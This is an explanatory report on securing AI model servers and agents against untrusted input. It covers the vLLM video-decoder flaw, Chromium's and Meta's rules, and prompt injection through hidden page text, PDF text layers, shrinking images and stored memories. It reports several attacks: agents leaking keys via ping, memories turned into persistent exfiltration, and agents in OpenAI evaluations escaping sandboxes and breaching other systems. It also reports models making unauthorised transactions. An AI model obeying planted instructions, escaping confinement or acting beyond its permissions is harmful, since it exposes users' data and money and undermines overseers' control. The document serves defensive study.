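A picture of a page has no working links or form fields, and the user cannot search it or copy text from it. Text recognition restores searching and copying, but it can misread words. The new file may also be much larger than the original. A ten-page contract takes up about 65 megabytes as raw pixels, although Dangerzone compresses the PDF it creates. The program takes up 2.2 gigabytes on a Mac because it includes LibreOffice and a Linux virtual machine (The Eclectic Light Company, *How to open a suspicious document or app*, 2026).

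Some of the losses are useful. The conversion removes metadata, hidden information about a file's author and history that could identify a journalist's source.

Rutkowska recommended the method for invoices and contracts of a few pages but not for long technical manuals, which people need to search. Users could open those in a disposable virtual machine instead, with all their features intact. Rutkowska also thought the sandbox might be able to return simple pieces of the document instead of pixels. This would preserve more features but give the receiver more to check. Developers of AI agents face the same choice, since an agent cannot fill in a form or follow a link from a picture alone.

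The method also works only if no other program opens the original. The Qubes converter hid the original after conversion so that users would not click on it by mistake. Rutkowska advised turning off thumbnails in the file manager, because drawing a thumbnail means parsing the file.

### Dangerous structure and dangerous meaning

Dangerzone removes the structure an attacker could use against a parser, such as a malformed font or a false offset, and keeps the page's visible content. Lee compares the process to printing a document and scanning it back in. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with* states that the result has the same content the screen would show, "nothing less and, crucially, nothing more".

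Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Security audit of new SecureDrop Inbox completed* describes a plan to use Dangerzone with SecureDrop, the foundation's system for receiving documents from sources. Dangerzone would convert the documents into pixels before they are printed. Pixels are enough for a printer, which prints words the same way whatever they mean.

The conversion does not stop prompt injection, because an AI agent's model has to interpret the words. An instruction planted in an invoice will still be in the picture, and text recognition may turn it back into ordinary text. A cautious journalist would probably find the instruction strange and ignore it, but a model might obey it. The conversion does discard text that never appears on the page, but the attacker can make the instruction visible.

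No length check can solve this problem. A genuine invoice contains instructions too, such as a request to pay a certain account by Friday. Whether the agent should follow them depends on what the user asked for and whether the user owes the money, and neither fact is in the file.

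## The vLLM video-decoding flaw of 2026

vLLM is a widely used open-source server for running language models. In February 2026 its developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-22778, that could let a stranger take over a vLLM server by sending it a link to a malicious video. The attack did not depend on how the model interpreted the video. It exploited a buffer overflow in a video decoder, the kind of bug that phone makers had been moving into sandboxes since Stagefright.

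### An error message and an overflow

NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes two weaknesses that an attacker could combine. When vLLM received an invalid image, the image library Pillow raised an error, and vLLM sent back the error message, which contained an address from the server's memory. Operating systems randomise such addresses so that attackers have to guess them. The leaked address cut the number of possibilities from 4 billion to about 8.

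The second weakness was an overflow in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format. FFmpeg is an open-source library that handles a wide range of audio and video formats, and vLLM used it through OpenCV, a library for processing images and video. Together, the leaked address and the overflow could let a remote sender run code on the server.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10. It affected only servers that offered a video model, from vLLM version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. By default, vLLM did not require users to log in. Operators could require an API key, a kind of password for programs, but vLLM did not check the key on every route into the server, so the attack was still possible.

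vLLM 0.14.1 removed memory addresses from error messages and updated OpenCV to a patched release, according to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*. Operators who could not update were advised to switch off their video models. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists three Red Hat AI products that the flaw could affect and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards.

The NVD entry for the flaw, last modified on February 23, 2026, has no notice that attackers have exploited it. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attack on a private server would show up there only if someone detected and reported it.

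Google had published the overflow on September 9, 2025, as NVD's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) records, almost five months before vLLM's advisory. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists every FFmpeg version before 8.0 as affected. But OpenCV comes with its own copy of FFmpeg, so an operator who updated the machine's main copy would still have had the old decoder inside vLLM. Microsoft had the same problem with copies of its font code after Duqu.

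The full attack best suits someone who can send requests directly to the server. A video from a stranger's website could also trigger the overflow if an AI agent passed it to vLLM, but the stranger would not normally receive the server's error messages and so would lack the leaked address.

### From a link to the vision encoder

Suppose a user sends a vLLM server a link to a video and asks for a summary. A process called the API server receives the request, downloads the file and passes it to OpenCV. OpenCV's copy of FFmpeg decompresses the video, and vLLM keeps a sample of the frames. Other general-purpose code then resizes the frames and converts them into an array of numbers. All of this normally happens inside the API server process.

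The array is simple compared with the original file. If vLLM keeps 32 frames of 640 by 360 pixels, with three bytes per pixel, it needs:

32 × 640 × 360 × 3 = 22,118,400 bytes

The API server sends its prepared array to the engine, a separate process that decides when each request runs. A worker process runs the model on a graphics processor. The model's vision encoder turns patches of the frames into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside the words in the user's question. Hugging Face's *Optimize multimodal deployments with vLLM* describes a setting that discards some of a video's tokens to save resources.

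The file is therefore most dangerous in the API server, which is also a very useful process to hijack. Every user's questions and answers pass through it. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, gives examples of credentials the process may hold, including cloud storage keys and tokens for downloading restricted models. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are in the worker's memory, but the worker loads them from files that the API server can usually read too if it runs under the same account.

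Splitting the server into several processes does not protect it much, because the split was not designed to contain an attacker. When vLLM runs on several machines, the connections between them are insecure by default, and the guide tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. An attacker who has hijacked the API server is already on that network. When vLLM uses Ray, a system for running programs across many machines, it also copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the workers, including any credentials among them.

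### Remedies that would have contained the flaw

This design combines all three risk factors in Chromium's Rule of 2: untrusted files, a decoder written in C, and a process with access to almost everything on the server.

Android's remedy, applied here, would have run the decoder in a separate process without credentials or network access. An attacker who exploited the overflow would then have needed another flaw to read users' requests or copy the weights. The sandbox would also have to include Pillow and any other image decoder, because attackers exploited a GIF-processing step that Apple had left outside its sandbox.

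This arrangement suits a model server well because the server needs only the array. The API server could check the number of frames and their dimensions, then confirm that it had received exactly 22,118,400 bytes, much as Dangerzone does with a page. Chrome's developers had to limit the number of processes because phones have little memory, but starting a process and copying 22 megabytes would probably matter much less on a machine that runs a large model. Using a new decoder process for each request would also keep a malicious video away from other users' files.

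Some servers decode video on the graphics processor to save time. A sandboxed decoder would then need access to the hardware's driver, and Project Zero used such access to escape the sandbox on the Pixel phones. Decoding in software is slower but avoids this risk.

Supporting fewer formats would have made the overflow unreachable. JPEG 2000 is common in digital cinema and archives but rare in the videos people send to a chatbot. In June 2026 JFrog described another serious FFmpeg flaw, in the decoder for MagicYUV, a video-editing format. Every default build of FFmpeg includes that decoder, so any program that opens video files with such a build can reach it. Operators can compile FFmpeg with only the decoders they need.

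Automatic memory checks like Apple's could have turned the overflow into a crash, but in vLLM's design a decoder crash also stops the API server and interrupts everyone's requests. Running the decoder in a separate process would limit that damage too. Rewriting the decoder in Rust would have prevented the overflow, but replacing all of FFmpeg's many decoders would be far more work than replacing Chrome's PNG decoder.

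### Changes to vLLM and similar servers

By September 2026, vLLM's guide had a section on limits for media files, which an earlier version lacked. By default, the server rejects downloads over 256 megabytes, images over about 179 million pixels, and audio files over 25 megabytes or longer than 10 minutes. The limits stop a small compressed file from expanding until it fills the server's memory, but a file of normal size can still exploit a decoder.

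The guide does not mention a sandbox for decoding media, but it does describe a container for vLLM's optional demonstration tool, which runs code that a model has written. That container can reach the network by default. vLLM can also run a separate "render" service that prepares requests for the model. An operator might be able to give this service fewer privileges than the rest of the server, but the guide does not present it as a security boundary.

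NVIDIA's Dynamo, a system that can run vLLM across many machines, rejects all media unless the operator enables it at startup. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* explains that this prevents a server from processing untrusted media unintentionally. With its vLLM engine, Dynamo supports only two video formats, H.264 and H.265, which is a useful restriction. It can send images to a separate worker for encoding, but the language model's own worker processes video, so this separation would not help against a malicious video.

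Other published flaws involve the steps around decoding. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* describes one in the code that downloads media for vLLM. A user could supply a link to an internal address, and the server would connect to it from inside the operator's private network. Sandboxing the decoder would not prevent this, because the download happens first. vLLM now lets operators restrict media downloads to a list of websites. The guide also suggests refusing redirects, because a permitted site could redirect the server to a forbidden one.

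vLLM also warns of a way for users to receive each other's media without any memory error. To avoid processing the same file repeatedly, a user can label it with an identifier, and vLLM stores the processed result under that label. If two users choose the same identifier for different files, the second user gets an answer based on the first user's file. The guide leaves it to users to choose identifiers that nobody can guess. Chrome's site isolation, by contrast, does not rely on websites to keep their data apart.

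### AI systems and the supply of decoder bugs

The record since 2025 suggests that many serious bugs remain in decoders, even in a library as heavily tested as FFmpeg, and AI systems are now finding them faster than volunteers can fix them. This is a reason for operators not to run decoders in a privileged process.

In August 2025, FFmpeg maintainer Michael Niedermayer reported in *fuzzer and security issues* that 17 security vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software, were open. He wrote that new reports seemed to be arriving faster, and that some now came entirely from Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities. The steady flow of security problems had helped delay FFmpeg 8.0.

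That autumn the maintainers complained publicly about a Big Sleep report of a bug in the decoder for a LucasArts video format. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the bug affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995. The maintainers objected that a very rich company was using AI to find flaws in volunteers' code without supplying fixes. Google was testing a policy of publicly announcing that it had found a flaw within a week of reporting it, then publishing the details after 90 days whether or not a fix was ready. According to TechSpot, Google argues that this speeds up fixes, while many open-source developers say it mostly adds pressure.

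The maintainers' complaint about the workload was fair, but the game's age does not make the bug harmless, because an attacker can choose which format to send. FFmpeg's developers have reason to keep supporting old formats for people who want to watch old videos, but a company running a model server could leave out most of those formats.

Leaving out obscure formats would not be enough, because AI systems have also found bugs in the most popular ones. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg's H.264 decoder. The underlying mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability after a reorganisation of the code in 2010. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Carlini and colleagues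 did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

The model found other important FFmpeg vulnerabilities, including some in the H.265 and AV1 decoders. The search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. FFmpeg 8.1 fixed three of these flaws, and many more were still in private disclosure in April 2026. This time Anthropic sent patches with its reports, and, according to PiunikaWeb, FFmpeg thanked the company for them.

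Fixing the bugs now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check reports and to write and deploy patches. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects of all kinds and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, about one in eight. Outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent most of its reports to maintainers without that check, so the total may include false alarms.

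The published findings include flaws in ImageMagick and libvips, which process images, and libass, which draws subtitles. Twelve of the findings are in LibreOffice, which Dangerzone runs in its sandbox, and some of those are in LibreOffice's code for fonts and PDFs.

In late November 2026, Debian's security tracker listed 211 FFmpeg flaws with 2026 identifiers as open in at least one version of the operating system. About 170 were open even in the development version, which usually gets fixes first. The tracker does not record how many of them AI systems found. Many are minor, such as memory leaks or errors that only crash the program, but dozens are buffer overflows or other writes outside the intended memory.

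These figures do not show how many bugs are left. A burst of discoveries may use up the easier ones, as Project Zero's fuzzing did with Windows fonts, and AI systems can also help write the fixes. But for now, an operator who installs every available update may still be running decoders with publicly listed flaws, and attackers with capable models can search the same code for more flaws.

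## Rules from Chrome and Meta for models that read untrusted input

Chrome's Rule of 2 forbids privileged code in an unsafe language from handling untrusted input, which is the arrangement that exposed vLLM. Chrome's guidelines for AI models extend the rule and also cover what the rest of the browser may do with a model's output. In October 2025, Meta adapted the rule for agents, which can do harm by following a stranger's instructions, even if their code has no bugs.

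### Models as memory-unsafe code

Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* point out that the software that runs a model is in practice written in a memory-unsafe language and may include functions for decoding images, audio or video. Chromium's developers therefore treat a model like any other unsafe code in the browser, which means it needs a sandbox if it processes complicated data from untrusted sources.

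A programmer adding a feature that describes the pictures on a web page could comply in two ways. The model and the image decoder could run together in a sandboxed process that serves only that site. Or a sandboxed process could decode the picture and send the model's process only a safe format, such as a grid of pixels. vLLM did neither, since it ran FFmpeg inside its API server.

The guidelines make an exception for text. A model that only tokenizes a string and then runs inference does not count as processing complex data. Both steps work much the same way whatever the words are, so a malicious sentence gives an attacker few ways to corrupt memory. The exception covers only memory safety, and the same sentence can still contain an injected instruction.

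A model file has a complex format because it describes a graph of computations. A website that supplies its own model is therefore supplying something close to a program, and Chromium's developers want a trusted process to control which operations that model can reach. Chrome trusts a model as much as the rest of its code if it can verify that the model came through Chrome's own update system, but it still does not trust the data the model reads.

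### Summaries and filters

If an attacker can control any of a model's input, Chromium's programmers must assume that the attacker controls all of the model's output. Chromium concludes that models "cannot be used to sanitize data". Programmers must parse the output in a sandbox or restrict it to a simple type, such as a list of numbers.

Suppose a developer, worried about instructions hidden in web pages, has one model summarise each page and gives only the summary to the agent that can use the user's email. Most summaries will be harmless, but a hidden instruction could make the summariser write another instruction into the summary. The agent should therefore trust the summary no more than the page. In practice, the agent might trust the summary more, as it might a document converter's error messages.

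Like a summariser, Chrome's OpenType Sanitizer reads an untrusted file and writes a new one. But the sanitizer follows fixed rules, so a programmer can work out what its output may contain, which nobody can do for a summariser.

A filter that labels each email "safe" or "suspicious" is easier to handle, because the program that receives the label has almost nothing to parse. An attacker who fools the filter can only make it give the wrong label. The harm depends on what the label controls. If it only sorts emails into the spam folder, the user sees an unwanted email, but if a "safe" label also allows the agent to pay the attached invoice, the user may lose money. A filter is a useful obstacle as long as material that passes it gets no extra privileges.

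Chromium's assumption is deliberately pessimistic. Someone who plants a sentence in a web page will rarely control every word a current model writes about the page, but the code that receives the model's answer has to be safe when they do.

### Meta's rule and an email assistant

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Until then, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

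- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta credits both Chromium's rule and the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending out its user's data. In *Chromium Docs*, Willison (2025) had already noted the trifecta's resemblance to Chromium's rule in August 2025. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes, such as deleting a file or making a payment.

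Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new emails, looks things up in old ones and sends replies. A spammer sends it an email with an instruction to collect the user's private messages and forward them. The attack works only if Email-Bot can read the spam (A), open the rest of the inbox (B) and send email (C), so removing any one of these abilities stops it.

Without A, Email-Bot reads only emails from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. But the user gets no summaries of anyone else's emails, and the protection is imperfect because a friend might forward a stranger's message or lose control of their account.

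Without B, Email-Bot can read emails from anyone and send its own, but it can't reach sensitive data or systems, so an attacker who injects an instruction has nothing to steal. Meta suggests using a test environment for this combination. An assistant without access to private emails probably couldn't do much for its user.

Without C, Email-Bot can read everything, but it can send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. It keeps most of its usefulness. Meta also warns that an attacker could make the assistant send phishing messages to the user's friends. Those friends would probably be on any list of trusted recipients, so the list would not stop the attack, but a person checking the drafts could.

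An agent that needs all three properties must start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions. Some agents can also change properties during a session. An agent might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems. It should not get that ability back afterwards, because the web pages are still in its context and could influence what it does with the company's data.

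### Comparing the two rules

The rules have similar names and both allow two out of three, but their parts do not match one to one.

| Chromium's Rule of 2 | Meta's rule | How Chrome removes it | How an agent's developer removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | A | Verify the source, or convert the file to a simple format | Accept material only from trusted people |
| Unsafe language | Not listed | Rewrite the code in a language such as Rust | No equivalent |
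| High privilege | B | Move the code into a sandbox | Withhold private data and logins |
| High privilege | C | Move the code into a sandbox | Restrict actions, or require approval |

Converting an image to pixels makes it safe enough for Chrome but not for an agent, because the agent can still read any words injected into the image. The agent's developer can only restrict whose words it reads.

Meta's rule leaves out Chromium's unsafe-language factor because every current model has the corresponding weakness. Under Chromium's rule, an agent would therefore start with one of the three risk factors and could add only one more, so it could read strangers' emails or hold privileges, but not both. Meta is more lenient, dividing privilege into access and action and letting an agent that reads untrusted material have one of them, reasoning that the worst attacks need both.

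### Models' resistance to injection in 2026

Rust prevents most memory errors, whatever file a program receives. A model that ignored injected instructions as reliably would be the equivalent for agents, and developers could drop Meta's rule. Models improved a great deal during 2026, but the published figures show they are not that reliable.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to instructions in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in OpenAI's own tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 attacks on the model in coding, computer use and other tool use. When the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

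Anthropic's results are also strong. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and attacks in a more general Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. That test used different attacks from OpenAI's, so the 2.0% and 8.5% rates can't be used to judge which company's model is more resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes, but adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

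Even a result of zero doesn't rule out vulnerabilities. If about 2.3% of the situations a browser agent meets were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 scenarios would still have a one in twenty chance of including none of them. Attackers also look for vulnerable situations instead of choosing at random.

The number of attempts matters too. A resistance of 99.79% means that 0.21% of attempts succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of 1,000 malicious emails would work is:

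1 − 0.9979^1000 ≈ 88%

This simple formula exaggerates the risk, as results for an older model show. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. The formula would make success practically certain after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%, presumably because attacks in some scenarios fail however often they are repeated, though still more than four times the rate for a single attempt. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so the rate in one setting is weak evidence of the rate in another.

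VentureBeat reported in May that safeguards around the model cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%. This is consistent with Chromium's rule that a filter's output is still untrustworthy, even though filters can catch attacks. Attackers can also adjust to a defence once they encounter it. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that attacks adapted in this way defeated most of the defences they examined.

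These figures are a good reason to expect fewer successful attacks on newer models, but a weaker reason to give an agent all three of Meta's properties, because they describe attacks already tried. Rust's checks also cover malicious files that nobody has made yet.

### Safe pairs, stored memories and approvals

Meta's diagram originally labelled each pair of properties "safe", which was too strong. An injected instruction could make a research agent with no private data post spam through forms on other people's websites. An agent that cannot send anything can still give its user a false summary. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover the agent's own mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. It describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. On that reading the rule is sound, because it aims only to break the most damaging chain of events.

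It can also be hard to tell whether an agent lacks a property. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and elsewhere, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read a secret key and leak it through the address lookup that ping performs. A developer might therefore have wrongly believed that the approvals removed C.

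Another objection is that Meta's rule treats a new session with an empty context as a fresh start, but many agents store memories for later sessions. The same paper describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's "Memories" feature. The app then kept sending the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, even if the user opened nothing untrustworthy in them.

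The rule can cover this case if developers treat a memory as untrustworthy whenever the agent wrote it after reading untrustworthy material. A session that loads such a memory then has property A from the start. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to isolate and review stored context so that it cannot redirect sensitive actions unnoticed. The same precaution should apply to files, calendar entries and anything else an agent writes in one session and reads in another.

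Meta concedes that the rule suits some popular uses badly, such as background tasks, where stopping for a person's approval is disruptive or ineffective. People may also approve requests without reading them. Meta is investigating whether other models could approve actions instead. That would save time, but the approving model may also read the attacker's words, and Chromium's assumption about output would then apply to its approval.

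A better compromise may be to ask for fewer approvals and enforce them more strictly. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked it to do. OpenAI's solution lets the agent handle routine invoices alone but requires independent approval for a new commitment.

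The approval has to be independent because a model might not stop when it should. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The model made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests without a policy on when to ask the user, and in 4.3% with the policy in its instructions. The tests were deliberately difficult and do not represent ordinary use, but they suggest that software outside the model should decide when approval is necessary.

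### Agents and operating systems

Two papers from 2026 argue that developers should design the whole system to assume that the model may do anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a process that the operating system does not trust. A reference monitor, code that permits or rejects actions under an explicit policy, should check everything the model tries to do. OpenSSH's privileged monitor does this for logins. A well-behaved model reduces the burden on the monitor, but the system's security should not depend on the model behaving well.

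The researchers examined eleven real attacks on agents and found that all of them sent information where it should not have gone. They argue that established security methods could have prevented many such attacks, but they identify several places where the comparison with older software does not hold.

Permissions are harder to set for an agent than for an Android app. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's user describes each task in ordinary language, and the task may change as the agent learns more. Someone has to turn a request such as "sort out my trip" into exact permissions. A model could write them, but then the monitor would be enforcing rules that nobody can prove correct. The researchers would like software to translate such requests into formal rules and verify the translation, but they expect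 any automatic check to be only probabilistic because ordinary language is ambiguous.

Operating systems have layers that enforce different kinds of rule. The kernel controls which files a browser can write to, and the browser controls which cookies each website receives. An agent turns a broad request directly into commands and clicks, with no such layers in between. This makes a rule like "do not share sensitive data" difficult to enforce, because the code that can block a network connection cannot recognise which data is sensitive.

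Tracking information through a model is harder still. Ordinary software can label data by its source and follow the labels as the data moves. But if a model reads a bank statement and a stranger's email together, nobody can reliably determine which influenced its answer, so the system has to give the answer both labels, much as Chromium assumes that one untrusted input taints all of a model's output. After enough steps, every piece of data carries every label, and the labels no longer help. The researchers suggest estimating each input's influence by removing or changing it and seeing whether the agent acts differently, but this is still a research problem.

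The researchers also consider whether very capable models will break out of any confinement. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to get around network restrictions and communicate between separate sandboxes. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them. The researchers attribute this to incomplete monitoring, because the package service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf. That explains the failure, but it also shows that their approach is demanding, because one overlooked service was enough to let the agents out.

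*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user instead of a process. The software that runs the agent corresponds to the kernel, the agent's tools to system calls and the model's context to memory. The researchers tested four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer and accept third-party add-ons. They attacked the agents through chat messages or malicious add-ons and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three trials.

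OpenClaw, the most popular of the four agents, was vulnerable to all 16 attacks. IronClaw, a version designed for security, was vulnerable to seven, although four of the other nine did not apply to it. All four agents let one user obtain another user's data and could send messages to people they had no reason to contact. Thorough sandboxing worked well. Nanobot, a deliberately small agent, resisted all five attacks on its sandbox once the researchers switched the sandbox on, but its developers leave it off by default.

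The tests mainly used one open-weight model that readily followed instructions, so they measured the software around the model more than the model's resistance to injection. Most of the attacks on IronClaw also worked when it used models from Google and OpenAI.

Pirch and colleagues point out that keeping data apart from instructions is harder for agents than for operating systems. A processor can mark part of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there, but no one has found a reliable way to do this for text in a model's context. Operating systems also give each program its own memory, whereas all four agents put the results of every tool into one shared context, where a malicious result can influence what the agent does with the next tool. The researchers think developers could solve this second problem by giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs.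 Some designs apply the same separation to the model itself by keeping untrusted text away from the part that plans the agent's actions.

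## Content that people and models see differently

Two programs can read the same bytes and reach different results. If one program checks a file and another acts on it, the check may give no protection. A PDF with a .gif filename reached the PDF decoder in iMessage this way.

An AI agent creates the same problem with everything it opens. The user sees a page in a browser or PDF viewer, while the model receives extracted text, an outline of the page, a resized image or a mix of these. Someone who looks over an invoice before giving it to an agent checks only what is visible on the screen, so the model may still receive a hidden instruction.

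### Hidden text in pages and PDFs

A web page's styling rules control the colour, size, position and visibility of its text. A browser applies these rules, but a simple text extractor ignores them and keeps even hidden text. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes a small test of this on a home system of AI agents. Saxton published a fake council web page about bin collections that contained six instructions for any AI that read it. One was to email configuration files to an outside address, and another was to tell the user that a £52 subscription was free.

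The extractor dropped two of the six instructions because they were in parts of the page's code that it does not treat as text. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text, although a person using a browser would have seen only one of them. The agents followed none of the four and gave the correct price. This test by one person on one page is good evidence about text extraction, which follows fixed rules, but weak evidence about how often models obey the instructions they receive.

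The text that software extracts from a PDF can also differ from the printed page. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) reports another small test by an individual, which used two versions of an algebra quiz. Both showed the same five questions and optional challenge, but the second version's text layer also contained a sixth problem and several instructions for AI systems. Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete answer sheet.

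Both assistants ignored the more obvious instructions, such as a request for a cryptographic signature. Both also noted that the sixth problem was not on the printed page, then solved it anyway. Howard ran each combination only once, so the test gives no failure rate, but it shows that hidden text can change an agent's work without resembling an attack. Hidden text in an invoice, for example, might add an item to pay for.

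A font determines which shape the computer draws for each character, so a font whose shapes do not match the characters can also show a person different words from the ones a program extracts. Chrome's font sanitizer would not necessarily stop this, because such a font can still be well formed.

A screenshot avoids these differences, but a model may read text in it that is too faint for a person to notice. Perplexity's agentic browser, Comet, lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, who work for the rival browser maker Brave, showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Comet could read nearly invisible text in the screenshot and treat it as a command. They reported the problem on October 1, 2025, and published it on October 21.

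### Images that change when they shrink

Shrinking an image combines or discards pixels, so a picture can look harmless at full size but contain readable text once shrunk. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) demonstrated the underlying attack on commercial image-recognition services, including those of Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. The original aim was to make the services mislabel pictures.

In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security company Trail of Bits, applied the idea to prompt injection. Researchers uploaded a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini model. The shrunken copy contained an instruction, and the model sent the user's calendar data to an outside email address. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the picture. The default settings for Zapier, a service that connected the model to the user's other apps, also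 allowed every action without confirmation.

The attack worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's Vertex AI Studio and an agent called Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the small one, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong image.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues had already developed a defence in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020). They say it prevents every variant of the attack, and they tested it against attackers who adapted to it. According to BIFOLD, a German research institute, the team also identified a few scaling methods that withstand the attack. Trail of Bits still advises against relying on the choice of scaling method, because the attack is not limited to the three common ones and software libraries implement each of them differently.

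The two positions are compatible if the deciding factor is the developer's control over scaling. A developer who runs every scaling step can choose a resistant method and test it. But the developer's application may shrink an agent's image before the model provider shrinks it again, and the developer may not know how the provider does this.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If an application does change an image, it should show the user the version that the model receives. The company considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive action. Refusing large images would be inconvenient, since an ordinary photograph may exceed the number of patches a model accepts.

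*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) presents detectors for these attacks, because preventing an attack does not reveal that someone tried it. Detection could help an operator find malicious images in a collection or identify the attacker. The detectors reliably caught attacks that changed the whole image, even when the attacker adapted to them. They also performed well when only a small part of the image had changed, which is probably closer to the case of a planted sentence.

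### Hidden instructions on real websites

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion archived web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injected instructions, then reviewed the matches by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Including cases from two other sources, they collected 15,387 injections, about 87% of which were invisible to people.

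Many of these injections would not reach a model either, because about half were in the headers that a server sends with a page, which a text extractor normally discards. Many were also meant to defend the sites they appeared on. Roughly 4,000 tried to protect content from AI systems and 3,000 tried to detect bots, while about 1,500 tried to manipulate someone's reputation. The total is a minimum because the search could miss injections in other languages, in unusual wording or in pictures.

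Google scanned several versions of the same archive and found that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so the rise may be from a small base. Most of what it found was unsophisticated, including pranks and attempts to promote a business.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a more serious attempt, a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a reviewer in actual use.

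*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes a fake documentation page found by the security company Zscaler. Hidden text on the page instructed coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. When Zscaler tested the page on its own agent in a sandbox, 4 of 26 models made the payment. SC Media adds that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested. There is therefore no sign that an agent outside the tests paid.

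### Reading only the picture

A developer can remove many of these differences by drawing the page as the user would see it and giving the model only that picture. Text that the browser never displays does not reach the model, nor does a PDF's hidden text layer. A misleading font loses its effect because the model reads the same shapes as the user. Dangerzone also converts files to pictures, to protect the computer from malicious ones.

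A simple format is not enough by itself, since even plain text discards the evidence of what was visible. Khodayari and colleagues tested this with 100 of the injections they had found. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them and supplied each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, and 1.1% with an outline made from the rendered page.

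With the server's complete response, including headers, the figure was only 0.2%, but this overstates the protection. About a quarter of those runs ended in an error, mainly because the input was too long for the model. A fifth of the runs with HTML also ended in an error. The outline caused errors in only 3.5% of runs, so comparing it with plain text is fairer. The test covered summaries and did not measure whether an agent would then take a harmful action.

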